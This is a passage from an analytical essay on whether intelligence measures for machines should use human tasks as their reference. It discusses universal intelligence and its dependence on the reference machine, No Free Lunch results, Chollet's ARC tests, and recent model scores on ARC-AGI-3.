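Each environment had three to nine cells with randomly generated connections. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved among the cells, each repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The player could see every cell but did not know which character was which, so it had to identify Good and then anticipate where it would go. A full test had seven environments, with 20 moves in the smallest and 80 in the largest.

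The researchers generated twenty such tests and gave each one to a person and to the program. The people were doctoral students and staff from a university department. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols on a screen. The researchers avoided marking Evil with a symbol like a skull and crossbones, because that would have given people a hint the program could not use.

On a scale from −1 to 1, where random play averages zero, the program averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. Twenty pairs are too few to show that the two were equally good, but the reported statistics imply a 95% range for the true difference from about 0.09 in the program's favour to about 0.05 in the people's, so a large human lead on these environments is unlikely. Both did worse on more complex sequences, and the correlation between complexity and score was stronger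 for the program (−0.44) than for the people (−0.26).

One of the program's advantages was that the researchers chose its two main settings by trying 400 combinations on randomly generated environments, whereas the people had no comparable practice. The environments were also much simpler than the theory requires, since Good and Evil never reacted to the player. Legg and Veness objected that this departed significantly from universal intelligence, and suspected that algorithms are well suited to such random patterns. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how humans would score on the full measure.

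Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they did not consider Q-learning very intelligent and that the results failed to represent the real difference between it and people. They thought the problem was probably the weighting, which favours environments too simple for any rich interaction. They wanted more weight on environments where agents build on earlier knowledge and interact with one another, and they hoped that further comparisons would grow into a discipline of "universal psychometrics".

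In responding this way, the researchers used a judgement about humans to check a measure meant to avoid such judgements. A strict defender of universal intelligence could have accepted the tie as a discovery, since Legg and Hutter had allowed for something like it. I think the researchers' reaction was more reasonable, because people can do many things that Q-learning cannot, and a general test should register at least some of them. But it means that even the designers of a non-human weighting did not trust it when it disagreed too much with their existing beliefs about people.

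### The weight on very simple environments

The complaint about simple environments applies to the theory as well as to this experiment. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, points out that almost all environments have a Kolmogorov complexity above 100, yet an agent's universal intelligence depends almost completely on the environments at or below 100. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had earlier estimated that the sixteen or so environments with a complexity of 4 or less would carry about 95% of the weight, so an agent that did badly in them would score poorly even if it excelled in more complex ones.

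Alexander's point shows that the measure gives almost no weight to most environments, but the same is true of any measure that divides a finite total weight among infinitely many environments. A finite number of them must hold nearly all of it. As many as 10³⁰ programs could fit within 100 bits, so the environments that remain could still be varied and hard.

The estimate of 95% would be more damaging, but it depends on how many environments there are at each level of complexity. A long program has less weight than a short one, but there are many more long programs, which partly offsets this. When Legg and Veness generated 200,000 usable BF programs, a significant share of the total weight fell on those with 20 symbols or more. They agreed that programs of fewer than five symbols produce dull environments, but by 30 symbols many of the environments seemed to them "quite incomprehensible".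 At a little over three bits per symbol, 30 symbols come to about 100 bits, so environments near Alexander's cut-off can already baffle people. This is a fairly good answer to him, although Legg and Veness published it eight years before he wrote.

But a long program does not guarantee a demanding environment. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment that is simple except for one part, which the agent can reach only by making a particular sequence of two-way choices. If the sequence has twenty choices, an agent acting at random will find the complex part about once in a million attempts. For reasons like this, they think agents typically find complex environments much simpler than they are. If so, even the weight on long programs goes mostly to simple patterns.

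Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they wanted to reward the use of Occam's razor. They add that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. Rewarding Occam's razor explains why the weights should fall as complexity rises, but not why they should halve with each added bit. Legg and Hutter chose halving because a bit has two possible values. That makes it a natural choice, but a slower decline would also favour simple environments.

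Other researchers have proposed ways to give complex environments more weight. Bill Hibbard would leave out every environment below a minimum complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that nobody knows where to set this minimum, and that a test without simple environments cannot measure weak agents. Chris Wallace described weights that fall very slowly as complexity increases but still add up to 1. The anytime test adjusts the complexity of its environments to the agent. Each change might produce a better test, but the test's designer has to decide how much complex environments should count, because the idea of simplicity does not determine this.

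## The reply that every weighting depends on an observer

Somebody has to choose the reference machine for universal intelligence, the computer that settles how long each program is, and the main reply to the anthropocentrism objection starts from this choice:

1. A measure that ranks agents across many tasks needs a weighting.
2. Neither the tasks themselves nor the mathematics of computation picks out one weighting as the right one.
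3. Therefore somebody has to choose a weighting, in the light of interests, knowledge or conventions.

If this is right, critics cannot fault human-referenced measures just for depending on an observer, because simplicity weighting depends on one too. Showing that the observer has to be human would take a further argument.

Hardly anyone would dispute the premises for a list of office tasks. Simplicity weighting is the harder case, because Legg and Hutter claim that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria". They also concede that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of two agents. Both statements can be true only if such changes are too small to matter or if one reference machine is the correct one.

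### How far a change of machine can move a score

The hope that the machine hardly matters rests on the *invariance theorem*, which limits the effect of a change of machine to the length of a translator program. Let c be the length in bits of the longer of the two translators between machines 1 and 2. Then for every object x,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

The same c holds for every object, so it becomes negligible for complex ones. If the shortest program for a text takes a million bits, 20 bits more or less make no practical difference.

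The weights, however, are powers of two, so a difference of c bits can change a weight by a factor of up to 2^c. For c = 20, that is about a million. If one environment's description gets 20 bits shorter and another's gets 20 bits longer, the ratio of their weights changes by a factor of about a trillion.

For prediction, the theorem gives enough protection anyway. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers a predictor that uses simplicity weights to guess a sequence of 0s and 1s generated by some program. The predictor makes only a limited number of mistakes, and a change of machine adds at most a constant to that limit. The predictor can recover from a bad start because it sees the correct answer each time, whether or not it guessed correctly. An agent that acts may not recover, because it sees only the results of its own actions, and one early action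 may cut it off from everything else. Leike and Hutter show that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest universal intelligence.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, had already described a machine that favours a single environment. Suppose the favoured environment is chess against a fixed opponent. The new machine treats programs as follows:

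- If the program is just "1", the machine runs chess.
- If the program starts with between one and ten 0s and then a 1, the machine never halts.
- If the program starts with eleven 0s, the machine discards them and runs the rest as an ordinary machine would.

This machine is still universal, because it can run every program that the ordinary machine can. But chess now has a weight of one half, and all other environments together weigh less than 0.001. An agent's score is therefore half its chess result plus a tiny remainder. Deep Blue, which scores very low in Legg and Hutter's account, would rank near the top.

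Leike and Hutter's construction is more drastic. Hutter, who had helped to devise the measure, was now helping to demolish a claim about it. Take the agent with the highest score under some simplicity weighting and look at its first action. Now define an environment that pays nothing for ever if an agent starts with that action, and pays the maximum for ever if it starts with any other. Give this environment 99.9% of the weight and the old mixture of environments the remaining 0.1%:

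new score = 0.999 × (result in the new environment) + 0.001 × (old score)

The agent that previously scored highest gets 0 in the new environment. Its old score was at most 1, so its new score is at most 0.001. Any agent that makes a different first move gets 1 in the new environment and scores at least 0.999, even if it does nothing sensible afterwards. If an agent's first move is fixed, that move alone determines whether it scores at most 0.001 or at least 0.999.

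The new weighting still satisfies the formal definition. Every computable environment keeps some weight, and dividing the old weights by a thousand is like making each description about ten bits longer. No computer can run AIXI, but this doesn't matter because the new environment needs to contain only AIXI's first action.

By a similar method, Leike and Hutter prove that for any *computable policy* (a rule for choosing actions that a program can follow), some machine makes that policy nearly optimal. Suppose the policy is to do nothing. They define an environment that behaves like the old mixture as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever after the agent does anything else. On a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, an agent that departs from the policy can expect almost no further reward. Doing nothing then scores almost as high as any policy can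 on that machine, though the highest possible score may itself be low.

They call such a weighting dogmatic, and it can also make an agent that relies on it perform badly. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic weighting can keep AIXI on a policy that predicts only a third of the bits correctly, while guessing by coin toss would get half right.

Leike and Hutter also found a machine on which all agents tie if only the first *m* actions count. Suppose each action is a 0 or a 1. Every program on this machine begins with *m* extra bits, and the machine reverses the agent's action wherever the corresponding bit is 1. Each string of *m* bits has the same weight, so for every program that leaves an action unchanged, an equally weighted one reverses it, and the agent's choices cancel out.

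AIXI can therefore rank first, rank almost last or score the same as an agent that does nothing, depending on the choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective". Their proofs show that the definition alone puts no useful limit on how much the choice of machine can affect an agent's score, but they don't establish how large the effect is among machines that a researcher would actually use.

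### Comparing agents without weights

A tester could try to avoid choosing weights by counting one agent as better only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Economists call an option *Pareto optimal* if no alternative is better in this sense. If some agents were Pareto optimal and others were not, we would have at least a partial ranking that did not depend on anyone's weights.

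Leike and Hutter prove that this ranks nothing. In the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, including doing nothing.

For any policy, no challenger can do at least as well in every environment and better in some. A challenger that does better somewhere must act differently from the policy after some history. Another environment can replay that history, then give the maximum reward forever if the agent takes the policy's next action and zero forever if it takes any other. The policy beats the challenger there. This environment is computable because it contains only a finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments" because every policy has some that favor it over its challengers.

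Reporting each agent's worst or best result fails for a simpler reason, which is that these results are the same for every agent. One computable environment always gives zero reward, and another always gives the maximum, whatever the agent does.

This establishes the first premise for the class of all computable environments. With a short list of tasks, one system may well beat another on all of them, in which case comparing the two requires no weights, but someone still has to choose the tasks.

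### Equal weights and the No Free Lunch theorem

The *No Free Lunch theorem*, which has several versions, shows that all algorithms perform equally well on average when all possible problems of a given kind have equal weight. Equal weights may look like the natural way to avoid favouring anything, but applied this broadly they cannot rank one algorithm above another.

Suppose the sky is either blue or green each day, and a learner sees it on two days and predicts its colour on the third. If all eight possible three-day histories have equal weight, then after two blue days a third blue day is as likely as a green one, because one history of each kind remains. The same is true after any other pair of days, so a learner who always expects the colour to stay the same is right half the time, as is one who always expects it to change.

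*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) states the general result for classification, the task of labelling items after seeing some labelled examples. If every possible labelling gets equal weight, the examples carry no information about the remaining items, so every algorithm mislabels on average half of them when there are two possible labels and nine tenths when there are ten.

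Hibbard proved a version for agents that act in environments modeled as finite-state machines, which are devices with a fixed number of internal states. Each action moves the machine to another state and produces a reward. If all machines with the same number of states get equal weight, and no machine ever returns to a state it has left, then every agent gets the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores 0.5.

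For any state and action, the proof pairs each environment that gives a reward of 0 there with one that gives a reward of 1 and is otherwise identical. An agent can reach that state only once, so it behaves the same way in both environments until then. Across all the environments, each reward therefore occurs equally often, whatever the agent does.

The condition about states is essential, because an agent that came back to a familiar state could repeat an action that had earned a high reward there. Hibbard defends the condition by citing the second law of thermodynamics, under which the universe never returns exactly to an earlier state. People learn anyway, because new situations resemble old ones. With equal weights, an agent can learn nothing from such resemblance. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure has to weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

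Lattimore and Hutter similarly argue that weighting all problems equally is a strong and implausible assumption about the world, rather than the absence of one. Under equal weights, even if the sky has been blue for a thousand years, it is just as likely to be green as blue tomorrow. Almost all of the problems in a uniform average are random, and they find these no more interesting than predicting coin tosses. The problems that people want to solve have structure. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some algorithm does better than chance when problems are weighted by simplicity.

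They admit that this result is "extremely weak". The proof needs only an algorithm that predicts the same label again when every example so far has had that label. The algorithm beats chance, though possibly by a tiny margin, because the simplest rule, "everything has this label", keeps a fixed share of the weight however many items there are.

Lattimore and Hutter therefore add a stronger result for an algorithm that picks the simplest rule consistent with the examples. The algorithm does well on any structured problem if the examples are varied enough, even if there are few. Variety matters because the algorithm can fail completely on a poor sample. Suppose the items are the sixteen four-bit strings and the label is the first bit. If the algorithm is given only the eight strings that start with 0, the simplest rule is probably "always 0", which is wrong for the other eight.

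Lattimore and Hutter call the preference for simplicity a *universal* bias because it favours no class of structured problems over another, but this holds only in the long run. Their limit on the number of errors includes constants that they put at around 100 to 500 bits each, and these depend on the reference machine. Suppose a rule takes 100 bits to describe, the algorithm sees labels for a tenth of the items, and the constants are all 500 bits. With a million items, the theorem guarantees an error rate of around 1%. With 10,000 items, the guarantee is worse than tossing a coin. They acknowledge that the machine can matter a good deal for small problems. Legg and Hutter's measure puts most of its weight on environments with short descriptions, so it has no comparable long run in which the choice of machine stops mattering.

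Much the same is true of learners as of measures. Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019) prove in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* that an algorithm with no bias towards its target does no better on average than picking at random. For example, if the target is one item in a thousand, then without such a bias at most one data set in 500 will give the algorithm a success rate of at least one half per attempt. They also prove that bias towards some targets is always matched by an equal bias against others.

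James McDermott objects that No Free Lunch results matter little in practice, because engineers tailor algorithms to the problems they face. Montañez and colleagues answer that their theorems do not require the full set of problems. That is a fair answer for their result about data sets, but their balance of biases still counts every possible target of a given size equally, including targets nobody will ever look for, on which poor performance does not matter to anyone.

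The theorems thus count against equal weighting, the obvious candidate for a neutral choice. They give us a reason to prefer weightings that reward learning from experience. But that reason comes from what we know about our world and what we want from a learner, and many weightings reward such learning.

### The search for a natural machine

Defenders of simplicity weighting can say that the machines in these proofs are contrived, since nobody would design a computer whose shortest program is chess. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, and on the machine that makes every agent tie, even the shortest program has more than *m* bits. Legg and Hutter report that the ranking of simple agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. Legg and Veness call dependence on the choice of machine perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure, but they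 also got sensible results from the first simple machine they tried.

This evidence makes it unlikely that every small change of machine produces chaotic results. But it covers few machines and mostly weak agents, and the researchers judged the results sensible because the agents ranked in the order they expected. We can recognise a machine with a built-in bias towards chess as unnatural because we know what chess is. It is harder to recognise the biases of an ordinary-looking machine, particularly if we share them.

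Defenders therefore need a definition of "natural" that does not rely on recognising it. One suggestion is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. A low enough limit on translator length would exclude Hibbard's chess machine, because a translator for it has to contain a description of chess.

A limit on translator length works less well against simpler preferences. In Leike and Hutter's dogmatic construction, a number ε sets how strongly the weighting punishes departures from a favoured policy. When ε is 0.001, the translator that runs the standard machine on the rigged one needs only about ten bits. The translator in the opposite direction has to describe the standard machine, ε and the favoured policy, but that policy can be very short, such as "do nothing". Judging by Lattimore and Hutter's estimates for simple transformations, translators between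 any two ordinary machines probably need some hundreds of bits, so a limit loose enough to admit both machines might well admit the rigged one too. A very strict limit would admit only close copies of the standard machine. And as Leike and Hutter point out, somebody still has to choose the standard machine.

Markus Müller tried to do without a standard by ranking universal machines according to how easily other machines imitate them. The method resembles ranking web pages by how often a reader who clicks links at random lands on them. The process starts by feeding random bits to any universal machine. Sometimes the bits form a translator that makes the machine imitate another universal machine, and short translators turn up more often than long ones. The process then continues from the imitated machine. If it settled into a stable pattern, called a *stationary distribution*, the share of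 time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine is.

In 2007 Legg and Hutter mentioned Müller's early work as an attempt to make the weights "completely unique and objective". In 2010 Müller showed that no stationary distribution exists. This is a setback, because he had made a serious attempt to derive the reference machine from the mathematics of computation alone. Someone may still find a different criterion that works, and Leike and Hutter say only that no answer is in sight.

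Hibbard instead chose a machine openly for its fit with our world. He proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language that works with numbers. Numbers make it easy for one situation to be close to another, and in a short numerical program similar actions usually have similar effects, so an agent can learn from situations that nearly repeat. Hibbard acknowledged that building in arithmetic would tilt the weights towards environments that resemble the physical world, and he wanted that. In his view, our definition of intelligence ultimately depends on intuitions we form by using our minds in this world.

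This is a sensible engineering decision, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that the weights are independent of an observer. It also makes universal intelligence more like the human-referenced measures it was supposed to replace. The environments need not contain any human task, but the designer still picks the language because people have found it good for describing what they observe.

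Alexander doubts that anyone will prove many results about the measure that hold for all reference machines, because a theorem would either depend on the particular choices in the definition or be too general to tell us much. The proofs about rigged machines suggest that he is right as long as any universal machine can serve as the reference.

### Is simplicity the right thing to weight?

Even a perfectly natural machine would not explain why simple environments should count for more. Hibbard noted that Occam's razor favours short programs when they are answers, such as hypotheses about what produced some data, but in universal intelligence the programs are closer to questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so arguably they should carry more weight. He recognised that the weights must eventually approach zero, but this does not require them to decrease from the start.

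In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025), economists who study decisions made with incomplete information, criticize the appeal to Occam's razor. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they observe that simplicity and complexity coexist throughout nature. Computer scientists have good arguments for preferring simple models, but these concern how much computation a model needs and how well its predictions carry over to new data, and they do not depend on the truth being simple.

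Dominitz and Manski also complain that "simplicity" is vague. This is only half right about Legg and Hutter's measure, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact once a reference machine is chosen, although the choice of machine is still vague. Dominitz and Manski's main criticism is stronger, but it applies to the weights as a forecast of which environments an agent will meet. Legg and Hutter could consistently answer that the weights are meant to reward agents for reasoning by Occam's razor, but the weighting would then be a decision about what deserves a reward.

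One respectable way to compare options in decision theory is to multiply each result by its probability and add up the products. Dominitz and Manski describe two others. *Maximin* picks the option with the best worst case. *Minimax regret* looks at how far each option falls short of the best possible result in each situation, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. They hold that nothing in decision theory makes any of the three more intelligent than the others.

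Neither maximin nor minimax regret gives a useful measure over all computable environments. Every agent scores zero in its worst environment, so maximin ties them all. Minimax regret ties all deterministic agents, because for each one some environment gives no reward after the agent's first action and the maximum reward after any other. Both methods can rank agents once somebody has narrowed the set of environments. Dominitz and Manski regard that step, specifying a realistic set of possibilities, as where intelligence shows.

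Bennett (2023) argues in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* that what a program does depends on the hardware or other system that interprets it, and whether it succeeds depends on its environment. If f₁ is the program, f₂ the interpreter and f₃ the environment, success is a property of f₃(f₂(f₁)), and a claim about f₁ alone is subjective. Bennett calls the mistake of treating performance as a property of software alone "computational dualism", after Descartes' separation of mind and body.

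This describes one of Leike and Hutter's results well. AIXI built around a dogmatic machine may score close to the minimum on a measure that uses another machine, and the interpreter inside the agent causes the low score. But in the example with the punished opening move, the agent's behaviour is already fixed, so there is nothing left to interpret, and only the weights on the environments change. Scoring the program together with its hardware would not prevent that change.

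Bennett's own proposal also contains a weighting. He treats the agent as part of its environment and defines a task by its inputs and correct outputs, within a *vocabulary* of facts that a particular system can register. He then prefers the policy that meets the task's requirements while ruling out as little else as possible. His proof that this preference is optimal assumes that all tasks in the vocabulary are equally likely. He defends the assumption by arguing that otherwise the environment would favor some goals over others.

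But an environment without preferences can still make some tasks more common than others. The tasks that systems face depend on physics, evolution and what people want done. Changing the vocabulary also changes the set of tasks that share the weight, just as dividing memory into three abilities gives it three shares of an equally weighted test. Bennett does compare vocabularies, but he accepts that no finite system could use the ideal one, which would leave nothing out. His theory may still be a useful account of learning, but its weighting depends on someone's choices.

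### What kind of choice is left

The second premise of the reply is therefore well supported but not proved. Someone might still find a criterion that singles out one reference machine, and might persuade others that a measure of intelligence should reward simplicity on that machine. But every known weighting involves a choice, so the claim that universal intelligence involves no subjective criteria is false of any score that a person could calculate or estimate today.

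Even if every weighting depends on an observer, the choices need not be equally arbitrary. If a weighting puts 99.9% on one environment, the score measures how an agent makes one move and almost nothing else. A weighting spread equally over Hibbard's never-repeating environments gives a good learner and a random one the same score. Anyone who wants to measure learning across many tasks has a reason to reject both, whether or not they care about human tasks.

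Dominitz and Manski name two errors in judging what is possible, and a choice of weighting can involve either. "Incredible certitude" is confidence without evidence, like a weighting that puts nearly all its weight on one environment. A "nihilist" ignores credible information, much as equal weights leave out the regularity of the world. People can disagree about weightings between these extremes, and they can give reasons for much of their disagreement. If Hibbard's numerical language seems to favour the wrong environments, a critic can name them, change the language and check whether the ranking of agents changes.

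## The case for keeping human tasks as the reference

If somebody has to choose the weights anyway, a tester can openly choose human tasks and give reasons. Chollet (2019) gave such reasons in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He accepted much of the anthropocentrism objection, including the claim that human intelligence is narrow, but still concluded that an anthropocentric frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

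Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its built-in knowledge and its experience into skill at new tasks. Skill alone is not enough to show intelligence, because developers can produce it with hand-written knowledge or enormous amounts of training data. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

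Chollet uses this definition to turn the charge of anthropocentrism against people who complain that critics stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Nobody is born knowing chess, he argues, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that are also useful for many other tasks. We can therefore infer general intelligence from a person's chess, but not from the chess of a program that engineers built only to play it.

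Learning efficiency is always relative to some range of tasks, which Chollet calls a *scope*. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that no system can learn every possible task well. He also thinks human intelligence covers far less than the full range of tasks that could arise in our universe. If it covered them all, researchers could simply aim to copy the brain.

Chollet's clearest evidence concerns the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of points. With only a few points on a flat map, people quickly find a route that is close to the best. When asked for the longest route through the same points, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going next to the farthest remaining point. Chollet argues that people solve the first version by eye, using perceptual abilities that evolved for finding their way around.

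People are also good at navigating and packing shapes in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do either in four. They struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers or to plan more than a few years ahead.

Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. Someone who runs well will probably also swim and climb fairly well, so a set of athletic tests would show a general factor like the one psychologists find in intelligence tests. But the fittest person alive would not survive on Venus. He argues that human minds are likewise general over only a small share of conceivable tasks.

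He also concedes that intelligence tests have an anthropocentric bias. They contain only tasks that humans can do, and psychologists call a test valid if it predicts things that humans value, such as success at school. An octopus's camouflage is complex and highly adaptable, but people don't see it as intelligence because they can't relate to it as they can to language or tool use.

LeCun uses human specialisation to argue against human-level intelligence as a goal. Chollet instead concludes that if even human intelligence has a limited scope, every measure should state the scope it covers, and the tester needs a reason for choosing that scope.

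### From some scope to the human scope

Chollet says that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective". On that view, a tester may choose human tasks, but may also build a test around what octopuses do. He adds that we would not be interested in a system whose scope did not overlap with ours, or recognise it as intelligent. That is probably true, but it only shows that some overlap is needed. A machine might do a tenth of the tasks we do and a great many that we don't, and a measure limited to the shared tasks would leave out most of its abilities.

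Most of the argument therefore rests on Chollet's claim that human-relevant tasks are, "at this time", the only scope that we can meaningfully assess. On this view, human tasks are necessary for practical reasons, and perhaps only temporarily. Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues were able to calculate scores on randomly generated environments, though they distrusted a result in which Q-learning scored about the same as people. Their experience supports the weaker claim that we need humans to check whether a measure makes sense, even if its tasks are not human ones.

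Chollet was arguing against Legg and Hutter, who in his view want to measure all intelligence on a single absolute scale. His argument works against such a scale. But a defender of simplicity weighting could also set a definite scope, by naming a reference machine and admitting to having chosen it. The need for a scope would then be no reason to prefer the human one.

Human tasks also don't define a single scope for a test. GDPval covers paid work on a computer, Hendrycks and colleagues test ten mental abilities, and Chollet's own test consists of puzzles with coloured squares. All three use humans as the reference, yet a system could do well on one and badly on another. A tester who has chosen human tasks must still decide most of the weighting.

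### Reasons for choosing human tasks

One reason to prefer human tasks is that we can tell whether the answers are right. But checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so we can also check answers to some tasks that people do badly. Someone who is bad at finding long routes can still add up the distances on two routes and see which is longer, and we can check a ten-digit multiplication with a pocket calculator.

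Some very human tasks have no answer that people agree on. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine existing tests of social, moral and everyday reasoning. On average, their answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time. Wanting answers that can be checked is therefore a reason to prefer well-defined tasks, whether or not humans do them.

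Human testers help to check the tasks themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation about the third version of Chollet's test, describes how the developers watched replays of people getting stuck to find unclear rules and accidental jumps in difficulty. If they had tested a level only on programs and all of them had failed, it would have been harder to tell whether the level was difficult or broken. A recorded solution to a task beyond human ability could prove that the task is solvable, but not that a test-taker could reasonably be expected to solve it.

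Another reason is that we care about the results of human tasks. This is a good reason to give weight to tasks that matter to people, including those that people cannot do themselves, such as predicting the structure of a protein. It does not directly support using puzzles with coloured squares, since hardly anyone needs them solved. Their use has to be justified by showing that scores on them predict something people do care about, and Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that he had not yet shown this for his own test.

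Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared language models' scores on the first two versions of Chollet's puzzle test with their scores on LMArena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer, and found only a limited correlation. This is a reason not to use the puzzles to choose a chatbot. It is weaker evidence that they fail to measure the ability to learn, since people may prefer an answer for its style.

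Dhar and colleagues would rather measure *generality*, which they define as average performance over a stated distribution of tasks. They say that evaluation should reflect what we care about, so human interests would presumably guide the choice of distribution. Their proposal therefore still uses a human reference, but with less emphasis on puzzles and more on practical work.

The remaining reason is that humans are the one example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts. This makes them useful for catching bad measures, since a test that ranked people below a thermostat would be suspect. But, as with French's seagulls, a single example cannot show which of its features are essential.

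In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) calls human intelligence a "sample of one" and treats this as a limitation to manage. His proposed necessity test keeps a candidate requirement only if a system without it would fail across some significant class of tasks. He also demands support from at least two independent traditions of evidence.

The necessity test addresses the right question, but it is hard to apply without a second example of general intelligence. Bakshi draws on AI research and three fields that mainly study people: anthropology, law and economics. He argues, for instance, that a system's symbols must refer to things in the world, partly because the system could not otherwise be a witness or sign a contract. But those are ways of taking part in human institutions, and it is at least debatable whether every general intelligence would need to do so.

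Humans may also not be the only example of general intelligence. In *The limits of machine intelligence*, Shevlin, Vold and colleagues (2019) think that humans are the best example, but they also find general intelligence in many animals, citing the social learning of bees and the memory and tool use of crows and their relatives. Even if they are right, humans may still be the clearest example.

The three reasons favour different tasks:

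| Task | Can people check the answer? | Do they care about the result? | Do they do it well unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two ten-digit numbers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predicting a protein's structure | Yes, by experiment | Yes | No |
| Completing a symmetrical pattern of coloured squares | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Judging whether a remark is supportive | Not reliably | Yes | No agreed standard |

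A measure built on the first two reasons would include many tasks that humans do badly. Only the argument that humans are the accepted example of intelligence favours tasks that people do well, and Chollet's test depends mostly on that argument.

### Human knowledge in the ARC tests

Chollet called his test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a diagonal line until it bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker then sees a new first grid and must build the matching second one. The test-taker gets three attempts, and only an exactly correct grid counts, regardless of the method used to produce it.

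The main human reference in ARC is the knowledge that its tasks assume. Chollet took it from *Core Knowledge*, a theory in developmental psychology that people are born expecting objects to hold together and to go on existing, and expecting some objects to be agents with goals. According to the theory, people also have an innate sense of small numbers and of simple geometry, such as the difference between inside and outside. ARC is meant to avoid everything people learn later, such as words, arrows and pictures of cats. Chollet notes that many other species largely share this innate knowledge, so the assumption is less narrowly human than it sounds.

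Chollet recommends comparing only systems that start with roughly the same knowledge, because a system that already knows more about a task has less to learn. A tester could in principle correct for the difference, but measuring everything a system knows is impractical.

This recommendation limits what we can learn from ARC about alien intelligence. A machine that could reason easily in four dimensions but had no concept of an object would presumably fail ARC. It would lack knowledge that the test assumes, so by Chollet's rule we could not conclude that it was unintelligent. The rule also excludes systems that start with much more relevant knowledge than people have, which became a practical problem once companies trained models on very large amounts of data.

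ARC-AGI-3 replaces the single puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and receives no instructions, so it has to discover both the rules and the goal. For each level, the developers took a baseline close to the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system's score on the level is

(baseline actions ÷ system's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight than earlier ones. A system gets little credit for beating the baseline, because the formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and each game's contribution at 100%.

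The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of these games, which is true because the developers kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished every level. A typical person might well fail some of the games. The baseline for each level also leaves out everyone who failed it, so it is slightly higher than the average player's performance.

An earlier paper, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), gives "easy for humans, hard for AI" as a guideline for designing tasks. Such tasks help identify what machines still lack. But the guideline guarantees a large human lead at the start, just as a test of ten-digit multiplications would guarantee a large lead for machines. A low score on a new ARC test shows a particular weakness, but it is a poor estimate of how far machines are behind people overall.

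### How machines have done on ARC

The first version of ARC remained difficult for AI systems for several years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, rising from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to remarks by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" in ability.

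ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of thirty seconds. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two solved it. The winning entry in that year's competition, which limited entrants' computing power, scored 24%.

The foundation now believes that model developers have overfitted both of these tests, intentionally or not. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the correct ones. The foundation's evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model, referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 while solving a puzzle. This is ARC's own numbering, which nobody had told the model about. This single example shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much of its score came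 from practice.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the gap between humans and leading models was wide, with the best model scoring 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% and 0.18% for two later models. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September 2026, though the page also gives Astra a second score of 99.9%.

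The two scores come from different *harnesses*, the programs that connect a model to a test. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The like-for-like figure is 62.7%.

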